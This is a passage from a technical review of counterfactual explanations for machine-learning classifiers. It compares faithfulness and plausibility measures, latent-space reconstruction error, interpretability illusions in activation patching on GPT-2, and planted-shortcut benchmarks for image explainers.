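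Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision-maker could tell an explanation from an attack. Knowing which algorithm found the change isn't enough. People can understand a change to someone's income whichever method found it, and by Freiesleben's definition it is adversarial only if the new decision is wrong. The experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues included no images, so they don't show how often a search produces imperceptible changes.

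### Why changing the prediction is not enough

The example of the nine comes from Altmeyer and colleagues, who made three sevens from it. Two were the near-copy and the realistic seven from REVISE. The third came from a method that looks for inputs the classifier is confident about, without a generative model. It also looked like an adversarial example, because the network's confidence was a poor guide. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven, so checking the prediction can't show which one explains the network best.

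Their answer, as the first section explained, is to ask whether a counterfactual could have come from $p_\theta(x \mid y_{\text{foil}})$, the distribution of inputs that the network's parameters imply for the foil class. To sample from this distribution, they start from a random input and repeat the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\varepsilon_j^2}{2}\, \nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y_{\text{foil}}) + \varepsilon_j r_j .$$

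The energy $E_\theta$ is the network's score for the foil with the sign reversed, and $r_j$ is random noise. Each step raises the foil's score and adds a random nudge. After 500 steps, the result is one example of what the network treats as typical of the class. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual $x'$ is its average distance from a set $S$ of such samples:

$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \text{dist}(x', x).$$

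Implausibility uses the same formula, with real examples of the foil class in place of the samples.

This is a clear way to measure something that other studies leave vague, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the samples are rough. Altmeyer and colleagues use the common shortcut of setting the noise size separately from the step size. For their step size, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, but they use 0.01, so the process mostly climbs towards the highest score instead of exploring the whole distribution. For real datasets, they also draw only ten samples at a time.

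The second weakness is that the energy uses only the foil's score, but the decision depends on the differences between scores. Wang and Wang's objection to explaining a single class's score also applies here. Two classifiers that agree on every input can have different distributions, so a counterfactual can be faithful to one but not the other.

### ECCCo and its results

Altmeyer and colleagues also propose a method, ECCCo, that looks for faithful counterfactuals directly. It solves

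$$\min_{x'} \; \text{loss}\big(M(x'), y_{\text{foil}}\big) + \lambda_1 \text{cost}(x') + \lambda_2 E_\theta(x' \mid y_{\text{foil}}) + \lambda_3 \Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are the usual ones for changing the prediction and staying close to the original. The third favours inputs with a high score for the foil. The last penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find which classes the classifier can't reasonably rule out for an input. $\Omega$ grows with the number of such classes.

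ECCCo normally searches the raw inputs. A variant, ECCCo+, searches a smaller space made up of the main directions in which the training data vary.

The table shows results for California Housing, a standard housing dataset. Lower numbers are better. The plain ensemble averages several ordinary networks. The networks in the joint energy ensemble also learned to generate realistic inputs. "Wachter" is the plain search over raw inputs.

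| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Plain ensemble | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| Plain ensemble | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Plain ensemble | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy ensemble | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy ensemble | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Joint energy ensemble | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy ensemble | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |

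On this measure, REVISE was no less faithful than the plain search on either classifier, although Altmeyer and colleagues worry that a generative model interferes with faithfulness. On the plain ensemble, its counterfactuals looked much more like real data, with half the implausibility, but were only slightly closer to what the classifier had learned, with 2% less unfaithfulness. The pattern was the same for a plain ensemble on tabular credit data, where unfaithfulness was 4.09 for REVISE and 4.10 for the plain search.

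On the joint energy ensemble, REVISE reduced unfaithfulness by 19% and implausibility by 40%. These networks had learned what realistic inputs look like, so moving a counterfactual towards real data also moved it towards what they had learned. A generator is therefore less likely to produce misleading explanations when the classifier has learned the data well, but a user who sees only a realistic counterfactual can't tell whether the classifier has done so.

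ECCCo was the most faithful method on the plain ensemble, but it beat the plain search by only 9%, and its counterfactuals were much less plausible. They were still closer on average to real examples (1.94) than to the network's own samples (3.69), so even they were far from typical of those samples.

ECCCo also has an advantage in this test because its third term lowers the same energy that guides the samples, so it optimizes something close to the measure used to evaluate it. El Zini and Awad (2022) have a similar problem with text in *Beyond Model Interpretability*. They define faithfulness mainly by closeness and connection to real examples, and find that a method using latent representations has some advantages over one that edits words. But they measure distance between latent representations, and they acknowledge that this helps explain the latent method's greater stability.

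For handwritten digits, the measure hardly distinguishes the methods. With a simple network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for the plain search and 0.248 for REVISE. With a convolutional network, all three scores were between 0.248 and 0.249. The measure therefore can't be used to determine which kind of seven is the more faithful explanation, although it was introduced to answer that question.

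### True to the model or true to the data

A similar disagreement exists over Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. Calculating it requires a rule for filling in the features that are still unknown. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes an interventional version, which draws the unknown features from their overall distribution regardless of the known ones, and an observational version, which draws them from their distribution given the known ones.

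Suppose a classifier's score equals its first feature, and the second feature is always an exact copy of the first. Both features average 0, and both are 1 for the input being explained. The interventional version gives the first feature a credit of 1 and the second 0, because the classifier never uses the second. The observational version gives each ½, because knowing either one is enough to predict the score.

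Researchers call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational version "true to the data". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

Searching raw inputs resembles the interventional version. It can reveal exactly which features the classifier uses, but it tests the classifier on combinations of features that may never occur. Searching a generative latent space resembles the observational version, because features that usually vary together also vary together in the explanation. An auditor therefore needs the raw-input search, while someone seeking advice may prefer the latent-space search.

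The comparison leaves out Altmeyer and colleagues' idea of faithfulness, which concerns the data distribution the classifier has learned. It also doesn't make an imperceptible change easier to understand.

### Changing the classifier instead

If an ordinary classifier relies on patterns people can't see, another option is to train one that doesn't. Adversarial training replaces the usual loss on each example with the loss after the worst small change:

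$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta}\, L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\big].$$

Adversarial training stops the classifier from benefiting from a feature that a tiny change could reverse. In tests by Crawford and colleagues on small photographs, attacks on such a classifier mostly used patterns in the data only once they could change each pixel by about an eighth of its brightness range. The training also protected the classifier against many blind spots.

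Ilyas and colleagues changed the data instead, building training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. They found that ordinary training on these images gave some resistance to attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy under a standard attack was only 2%, compared with 62% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* notes that removing non-robust features also reduced accuracy on natural images, as one would expect if those features were useful.

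In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer and colleagues use counterfactuals themselves to train the classifier. During training, the method repeatedly picks examples, chooses a random foil for each and searches for a counterfactual, usually with ECCCo. It then adjusts the classifier's parameters to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \text{loss} + \lambda_{\text{div}} \big[E_\theta(x^+ \mid y_{\text{foil}}) - E_\theta(x' \mid y_{\text{foil}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, \text{loss}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\, R .$$

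The term in brackets compares a real example of the foil class, $x^+$, with the finished counterfactual $x'$. Minimising it raises the foil's score for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual, so the next search is less likely to produce unrealistic counterfactuals. The adversarial term uses unfinished counterfactuals, which the search has changed only slightly, and trains the classifier to keep giving them their original label. $R$ keeps the energies from growing too large.

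The developer can also mark features that people can't change, such as age. The bracketed term then excludes differences in those features, which should make the classifier rely more on the others.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared the result with ordinary training on nine datasets, four of them artificial. The table shows some of their findings. A protected feature is one that the counterfactual may not change, cost is the distance between the original and the counterfactual, and a negative reduction is an increase.

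| Dataset | Reduction in implausibility | Reduction in cost with protected features | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary training | Valid counterfactuals, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial circles | 59% | 43% | 51% | 100% |
| California Housing | 11% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 66% | 100% | 94% |
| Credit card default | 10% | −18% | 100% | 72% |
| Census income | 0% | 4% | 99% | 68% |
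| Handwritten digits | 6% | −35% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports reductions in implausibility of up to 90%. That figure comes from the artificial circles dataset, on a second measure that compares whole sets of counterfactuals with real data. On the same measure, implausibility fell by 25% to 63% for the four real tabular datasets, and the result for digits was too uncertain to interpret. The table shows a small gain on digits, but the paper's examples are easier to recognise as digits than those from ordinary training.

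The new classifiers resisted adversarial attacks much better. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Protecting age also failed on that dataset, where the classifier became more sensitive to age. On the credit card data, sensitivity to age fell to zero.

Ordinary classifiers have many counterfactuals that exploit meaningless weaknesses with small changes to the input. The method aims to remove these, leaving only changes that are larger or harder to find, which explains some of the increase in distance from the original input and some of the drop in validity. For a classifier trained this way, a search over raw inputs can produce more realistic counterfactuals without a separate generative model, so less of the explanation depends on a second network.

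But the experiments mainly measure plausibility and cost. They rely on ECCCo to supply faithful counterfactuals, so the doubts about its measure of faithfulness apply to them too. Retraining also can't explain a decision the old classifier already made. Someone refused a loan by that classifier needs to know what it relied on, even if that was a pattern nobody can see.

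## What is lost in moving between latent features and the original input

A search in a latent space produces a vector, which must be turned back into an image, a text or a table row to show the person who asked for an explanation. This conversion can lose some of the changes the search made and introduce others.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder's encoder $E$ turns the input $x$ into latent coordinates, the search moves these to $z'$, and the decoder $D$ produces the counterfactual $D(z')$. The visible change has two parts:

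$$D(z') - x = \big[D(z') - D(E(x))\big] + \big[D(E(x)) - x\big].$$

The first bracket is the latent edit, the only part that belongs in the explanation. The second is the reconstruction error, which would appear even if the search had changed nothing.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to five times their savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and grants the loan if the total exceeds 5.5. An autoencoder has learned that savings are usually 40% of income, so its encoder stores only the income and its decoder calculates savings as 40% of it.

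| | Income | Savings | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £20,000 | £6,000 | 5.0 | refused |
| Reconstruction without an edit | £20,000 | £8,000 | 6.0 | granted |
| Reconstruction after a small edit | £21,000 | £8,400 | 6.3 | granted |

The error alone turns a refusal into an approval. Someone comparing the first and last rows would conclude that the applicant needs £1,000 more income and £2,400 more savings, but £2,000 of the increase in savings comes from what the decoder learned about typical applicants. Adding only the edit to the original record gives an income of £21,000 and savings of £6,400, and the lender would still refuse the loan.

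A developer can detect this by running the classifier on $D(E(x))$ and checking whether it predicts the same class as for $x$. Comparing the scores also helps, because the error may have moved the input most of the way to the boundary without crossing it. In the example, the error accounts for 1.0 of the 1.3 rise in the total. The same check applies to other approximations, and Canizales and colleagues found that SpLiCE's approximations often failed it on VGG19.

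One remedy is to add the edit to the original input, giving $x + D(z') - D(E(x))$, and search until the classifier assigns this sum to the foil. Feghahati and colleagues' CDeepEx works this way. For the loan applicant, an income of £21,700 and savings of £6,680 would be enough. But the detail this keeps from the original may not fit the edit. For example, if a decoder can't draw teeth and the edit closes a smiling mouth, the original teeth would appear on top of the lips.

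### One hidden vector, many inputs

If several inputs share the same hidden vector in a classifier, even a perfect decoder can't recover the original input from that vector. In the toy classifier, "clinic audit audit" and "surgery surgery audit audit" both have the hidden vector $(1, 0, 2)$, which gives accountant a score of 3 and the other two occupations 2 each. Both texts are valid counterfactuals for "clinic oral surgery", but only the first keeps the word "clinic". The final layer can't distinguish them, so choosing which one to show the user requires a further rule, such as changing as few words as possible.

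Image classifiers discard much of the information in their input. The blood-cell images that Chowdhury and colleagues used contain 49,152 pixel values, which a typical network of the kind they used reduces to a hidden vector of about 2,000 numbers, partly by averaging over a grid of cells. Many different grids have the same average. Their method, Mirror-CFE, needs a full grid to draw an image, so it applies a change in the average equally to every cell, which Chowdhury and colleagues call a trivial solution. A larger change to only the cells that show the nucleus would produce the same hidden vector, but perhaps a different picture.

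Some edited vectors have the opposite problem, because no input produces them, as with one of the toy classifier's projections. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an edit can leave the range of vectors that a network normally produces. Suppose the natural vectors for a class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. They prove that exchanging coordinates will eventually produce a vector outside the natural region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

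Grant and colleagues also tested three common ways of editing or rebuilding hidden vectors in real networks, and all three shifted the vectors away from their natural distribution. An unusual input might still produce such a vector, but the network's response to that vector may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary inputs.

### Directions that work through an unused route

An edit that moves latent features outside their natural range does no harm if leaving that range doesn't affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues contrast this with a "pernicious" case, in which the edit activates a part of the network that natural inputs don't activate. The output may then change as expected, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works.

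*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a network that copies its input. The network turns a number $x$ into the hidden vector $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first coordinate varies with the input but never affects the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is always zero, so the input affects the output only through the third.

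They then use activation patching, which copies part of a hidden vector from one run of a network into another. Suppose the current input is 1 and the other run's input is 5. Copying the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden vector from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the other run's output exactly, even though the patch doesn't change the third coordinate. The difference between the inputs comes from the first coordinate and reaches the output through the second, which is normally inactive.

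Concept erasure can fail in the same way. Removing the component along this direction from $(x, 0, x)$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output falls to zero. The contrastive direction avoids this fault because it comes directly from the final layer's weights. Patching along it changes the margin between fact and foil by exactly the difference between the two runs' margins.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The model should predict "Mary" rather than "John". They searched for a direction that encodes which name came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They searched inside one layer that earlier research had found unimportant for this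 task, and in the residual stream, the vector that carries information from one layer to the next. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, on average. A value above 100% means the average preference reversed.

| What the patch replaced | Inside the layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no route to the output | 13.5% | 127.5% |
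| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. For this comparison, Makelov and colleagues approximated the part with no route to the output using the three components that contribute most to this task. Inside the layer, most of the effect disappears without the part that can't influence the output on its own, and replacing the whole vector slightly strengthens the original preference. The researchers could even find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

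Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural hidden vectors vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation may include some of those directions. They also apply the test to the toy network's third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. After they remove the part that later layers ignore, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction that the network uses.

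That number holds only if the remaining direction keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, which raises the output to 5. But then the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because only one direction of $h$ affects this network's output. Without rescaling, the faithful direction keeps 20% of its effect and the illusory one 40%. The test therefore fails on the toy network either way, as Wu and colleagues say. The test is more informative for GPT-2, where the layer's output can vary in hundreds of directions.

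Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch inside the layer changed only 4.2% of predictions, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a signal, so one can matter without changing the prediction by itself. A second experiment, on factual knowledge, is easier to criticise. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may not have worked for anything else.

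The result for the whole vector is harder to dismiss, because that patch gives the layer exactly the values it takes for the other sentence, and GPT-2's preference does not weaken. A developer who relied on the DAS direction would be wrong about how GPT-2 handles ordinary sentences, unless two signals inside the layer normally cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues think is unlikely.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to test how often searches exploit such routes. The pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before, but an edited vector could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which edits depended on them. One task was to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When they trained DAS with the more easily detected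 kinds of pathway in place, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes.

Checking whether an edited vector looked natural did not expose these cases. On the same task, the distance to the nearest natural vectors did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a pathway. Liu and Chen had better results with a test that restricts every neuron in the later layers to the range it occupies for natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. But this test was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

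In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one grammar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits did. That experiment prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to contain the real signal, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

### Detail that bypasses the edit

A classifier can distinguish open mouths from closed ones without recording the pattern of someone's hair. When Chowdhury and colleagues decoded larger images from the hidden vector, the results looked blurry or artificial, which suggests that the classifier had discarded the fine detail. They restored it with skip connections, which copy features from the classifier's earlier layers directly to the decoder.

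The copied features describe the original image and are unaffected by the edit to $h$, so a decoder can use them to redraw the original despite the edit. Something close to this happened in a test on face photographs. Mirror-CFE therefore uses a controller that adjusts the copied features to match the edited vector and confines the changes to regions highlighted in the two classes' heat maps.

| Decoder | Valid counterfactuals | Average pixel change |
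|---|---|---|
| Skip connections without adjustment | 3% | 0.07 |
| Adjusted features, no limit on location | 78% | 0.14 |
| Adjusted features, changes limited to highlighted regions | 94% | 0.08 |

The full version is valid far more often than plain skip connections and changes the pixels only slightly more. But the heat maps help determine where changes can appear, so a lack of changes elsewhere is not evidence that the classifier ignores those regions. Similarly, the decoder receives the person's identity from earlier layers, so the identity is preserved whether or not the final layer encodes it.

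### Turning edited vectors back into text

Researchers who edit text representations have often not converted the edited representations back into text. *CausaLM* (2020) rests on the premise that comparing a text's representation with an edited version of that representation closely approximates comparing the text with a properly edited text. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) tests a similar premise on artificial data, where the researchers could edit the texts themselves and compare a classifier's responses. Real biographies seldom come with a matching version in which only the person's gender differs.

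Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, try to generate that version from the edited vector. They encode a biography $s$, apply an edit $f$ to its vector, and turn the result back into text:

$$s' = \text{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\text{enc}(s))\big).$$

The encoder has no exact inverse, so trained language models approximate one. One model proposes a text. A second compares that text's vector with the target vector and revises the text to reduce the difference, repeating both steps until the vectors are close.

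The study compared LEACE, which erases gender, with MiMiC, which changes the vectors of one gender so that they have the same average and spread as those of the other. Readers saw 82% of the women's biographies as men's after MiMiC edited them, up from 3% for the originals. The share of men's biographies that readers saw as women's rose from 10% to 86%.

When Avitan and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the vectors for women's biographies, the share of the resulting texts that readers took to be about men rose from 11% to 66%. The edited vectors may no longer have indicated a gender, but the inversion model usually generated a biography of a man rather than a neutral text. A user who saw only the text would think the edit had changed "female" to "male".

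The inversion also changes the text when there is no edit, which is the text equivalent of reconstruction error. Avitan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. With Mistral 7B, perplexity fell from 22.62 for the original biographies to 18.17 for unedited reconstructions. The three kinds of edited text scored between 18.29 and 19.14, so nearly all the difference from the originals came from the inversion.

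In one example, the original biography describes a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax, chosen for a professional list for 2017–2018. After the MiMiC edit, the biography is about "Ms. Wax", but the year is also changed to 2016 and a new list of specialties includes family law. The inversion model could have added the specialty itself, because Avitan and colleagues trained it further on biographies and it had learned what such texts usually contain. A reader would therefore need the unedited reconstruction of the same biography before concluding that the encoder associates women with family law.

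Their encoder was also a general-purpose text model, not an occupation classifier. One could apply the same procedure to a classifier's own representation, but the classifier's final vector might retain too little of the text to reconstruct it usefully. Other ways of generating counterfactual text also have side effects. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that two common ways of editing a language model often change the meaning of its text in unintended ways.

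### Turning edited features back into images

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use a design for images that keeps part of the reconstruction error out. They study vision networks that represent an image as a set of patches, with one vector $h$ for each patch, and use a sparse autoencoder to break each vector down into features. To multiply feature $k$ by $\gamma$, they don't replace $h$ with the sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. They add only the change that the edit makes:

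$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's strength and $w_k$ its direction. With $\gamma = 1$, the vector stays exactly as it was. A separate decoder then draws the image, and Gu and colleagues compare it with the same decoder's image of the unedited vectors. Errors common to both images therefore don't appear as part of the edit.

To test whether edited reconstructions help to identify a feature, an AI model was asked which of two new images activated the feature more strongly. On one set of bird photographs, it was right 73.0% of the time after seeing images with high and low activations, and 74.8% when it also saw the reconstructions. The reconstructions improved its accuracy in seven of eight such comparisons, usually by one or two percentage points.

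Gu and colleagues also fed the edited images back into the network to check whether the intended change was still present. Single patch features moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Features of the whole image, which they changed indirectly by combining many patch features, moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time.

The size of the change inside the network was a poor predictor of what survived. The table compares two changes that began at the same size, one made with a combination of 256 patch features and the other with a plain gradient edit, which moves the patch vectors in the direction that most increases the target feature.

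| Method | Change in the target feature before decoding | Change after decoding and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient edit | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| Combination of 256 patch features | 99.8 | 33.9 |

The gradient edit has by far the larger effect inside the network, but the image decoded from it moves the feature in the wrong direction. The combination of patch features still moves the feature in the right direction after decoding, though it loses about two-thirds of its effect. Anyone who shows users a decoded image should therefore report the effect measured from that image.

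Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, avoid the decoder by tracing a feature back to the patches of the original image that activate it. These are not always the patches where the feature is strongest. In one photograph, a feature they call "Despair" is strongest on an empty patch of floor, but the patches that activate it show spilled pills. They inspected 100 features in each layer of a vision network and found this mismatch for about 14% in layer 22 and very few in the early layers.

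This approach has no reconstruction error because the user sees only the original pixels. It shows which parts of the image matter to the feature, but not what those parts would have to look like for the classifier to predict the foil.

### What each feature space keeps and loses

| Feature space | What it keeps of the input | What it loses | How to measure the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Everything the edit does not touch | Nothing in translation, but an edit can break the usual relationships between features | Compare the counterfactual with real examples of the foil class |
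| Hidden representation | The information that reaches the classifier's final layer | Fine detail, often position, and which of several inputs produced the vector | Decode the edited vector, re-encode the result, and compare both the vectors and the margins between fact and foil |
| Generative latent space | Whatever the decoder can rebuild | Unusual details, which the decoder may replace with typical ones | Compare $D(E(x))$ with $x$, and the classifier's scores for the two |
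| Concepts | The properties on the list, as far as their vectors capture them | Everything the list omits, and sometimes related concepts that the edit should have preserved | Map the input into the concept space and back without an edit and compare predictions, then check the other concepts after each erasure |

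## What tests with known flaws and studies with people show

Nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from a large network, so most tests of an explanation compare it with a substitute for those reasons. Researchers can avoid this by planting a flaw. They give the training data a cue that predicts the class but isn't a legitimate reason for it, train a classifier, and confirm that it relies on the cue. They then know one of the classifier's reasons and can check whether an explanation reveals it.

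*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses images of a small square on a plain background. The correct class depends on whether the square is dark or bright, but in 98% of the training images the background's brightness also predicts the class. A classifier trained on these images got 97.5% of similar images right, but only 51.1% of test images in which the background did not predict the class. It relied almost entirely on the background, so an explanation that mentioned only the square would be wrong, even if it looked sensible.

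A classifier won't necessarily use a planted cue this heavily. When Delzer and Bender made sex an equally strong predictor of blond hair in photographs of faces, the classifier's accuracy still averaged 72.7% across the four combinations of sex and hair colour. An explanation of that classifier that mentioned only hair might be incomplete rather than wrong.

### Comparing methods on planted shortcuts

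In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of generating counterfactuals on classifiers with planted shortcuts. The first shortcut was a copyright tag in the corner of face photographs, which predicted whether the person was smiling. The second was the background in images of squares. The third was the hospital that supplied a tissue sample, since all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

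Three of the methods, DiME, ACE and FastDiME, already existed and use diffusion models. The fourth, SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), was the researchers' own. SCE trains a copy of the classifier whose output varies more smoothly, then follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model until the original classifier predicts the foil. At each step it restores regions of the original image to keep the change sparse. If the user wants a second counterfactual, SCE blocks the changes it made in the first.

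On the squares, Bender and colleagues measured how often the counterfactuals changed the background, relative to how often the background outweighed the square in the classifier's decisions. A faithful method should score about 100%. SCE scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%.

They also tested whether the counterfactuals could help to repair the classifier. A simulated user, who always knows the correct class, examines each counterfactual. If the classifier has changed its prediction but the correct class is still the original one, the counterfactual has exposed a mistake. It goes into the training data with its correct label, and the researchers retrain the classifier. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this removes on test data without the shortcut:

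$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% is therefore a gain of 50%. A negative gain means that retraining made the classifier worse.

| Method | Gain, faces with a tag | Gain, squares | Gain, tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 37.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 3.0% | 9.3% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 8.3% | −3.3% | 16.3% |
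| SCE | 69.6% | 93.4% | 22.0% |

SCE did best on all three, although its gain on the tissue samples was small. On the squares, Bender and colleagues also removed parts of SCE one at a time. When they stopped passing the gradient through the diffusion model, the gain fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is close to a direct comparison of searching with and without generative features, and searching with them did better. But almost any generator can learn to vary the brightness of a background, so the result might be different for a shortcut that is harder to generate.

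The gains of the weaker methods also depend heavily on the set-up. In a later study by some of the same researchers, DiME's gain on the squares was 69.1%, compared with 9.3% in the earlier study, and FastDiME's was 66.3%. SCE stayed at about 90%. The earlier study used an adapted pretrained classifier, while the later one used a classifier trained from scratch, which may explain part of the difference.

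### Does the change also fool a retrained copy?

To detect counterfactuals that exploit one network's blind spots, Bender and colleagues train a copy of the classifier to imitate its outputs, starting from different random weights, and run each counterfactual on the copy too. The non-adversarial rate is

$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals that change both predictions}}{\text{counterfactuals that change the original prediction}}.$$

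If a method changes the classifier's prediction for 50 out of 100 images and 40 of those changes carry over to the copy, its rate is 80%, because the 50 images whose prediction didn't change are left out. On the squares, ACE had a perfect rate despite changing the prediction for only 3.4% of the images.

On the faces with a tag, the rate was 100% for SCE, 56% for ACE, 15% for FastDiME and 12% for DiME. DiME changed the original classifier's prediction for 88.5% of the images, so it would have looked successful if only validity had been checked. The comparison favours SCE somewhat, because SCE also follows the gradient of an imitation of the classifier.

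The rate is higher when changes to an input affect features that the classifier and its copy share. This works well for planted shortcuts, because a copy trained on the same data will probably learn the same shortcut, but less well for other purposes. Suppose a faint pattern in the corner of a scan changes the diagnosis given by a hospital's network but not the one given by the copy. The rate counts the pattern as adversarial and lowers the explanation's score, even though the explanation is accurate about the network that diagnoses the hospital's patients. Anyone who defines faithfulness as accuracy about one particular model therefore has good reason to reject this measure.

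A high rate doesn't guarantee that a change means anything to people either. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adversarial pattern would pass the test if it fooled every network trained on the same data. The two networks might also change their predictions for different reasons. If a counterfactual alters both hair and sex, the original classifier could be responding to one and the copy to the other.

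### A classifier that uses two cues

The 2026 study includes a classifier that was meant to recognise blond hair but had also learned to use the person's sex, which predicted the label in 98% of its training images. The researchers explained its decisions with a new method, DiDAE. The method takes an image's representation in a pretrained network such as CLIP and moves it along a set of directions, some of which stand for named properties. It uses a linear approximation of the classifier to choose which way to move along each direction, and goes as far as the range observed in real images allows. A diffusion model then draws the result, and the original classifier labels it.

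DiDAE's edits usually changed either hair colour or sex, as intended, but they changed the prediction only about half the time. To see why, suppose a person's hair and sex each add 2 points to the classifier's preference for "blond". Reversing either contribution leaves a margin of $-2 + 2 = 0$, so the prediction could go either way. Reversing both gives $-4$ and reliably changes the prediction, but no longer shows that the classifier uses two separate cues. Validity and sparsity therefore conflict here, and a single edit that fails to change the prediction can still be informative if the user sees how far the score moved.

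The figures below are for this classifier. DAE is an older method that moves every image in one direction for a given classifier.

| Method | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 95.4% | 5.0% |
| DiME | 19.9% | 16.0% |
| SCE | 96.5% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 82.7% | 35.5% |

DAE's counterfactuals nearly always carried over to the copy but did little to repair the classifier. They change hair, sex and make-up together, so the simulated user probably accepts many of them as real changes of class and leaves them out of the retraining. SCE had the highest non-adversarial rate, but in a random sample of images it often worked by painting masks and textures onto faces. Bender and colleagues therefore trust the gain more than this rate. They acknowledge that the gain is a coarse measure, since a few good examples may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data. On the squares, DiME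 changed both the classifier's prediction and the copy's for only 8% of the images, yet its gain was 69.1%.

DiDAE can also search a large set of directions for the ones a classifier uses. In one test, the classifier distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, and the planted cue was a jet of water. According to the linear approximation, moving along the water-jet direction should have changed 444 predictions. After the diffusion model drew the images, the real classifier changed 109 of them, and a further check confirmed that the water-jet feature had moved the right way in 92 of those cases. The water-jet direction still ranked first. A direction labelled "hertfordshire" would have ranked second based on the latent space alone, with 309 expected changes, but only 4 were confirmed.

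The researchers planted this cue by filtering the training photographs with the same water-jet direction that DiDAE later had to find. The test shows that DiDAE can pick the right direction out of thousands, but not how it would handle a flaw that matches none of them.

### Repairing a classifier with counterfactuals or concept directions

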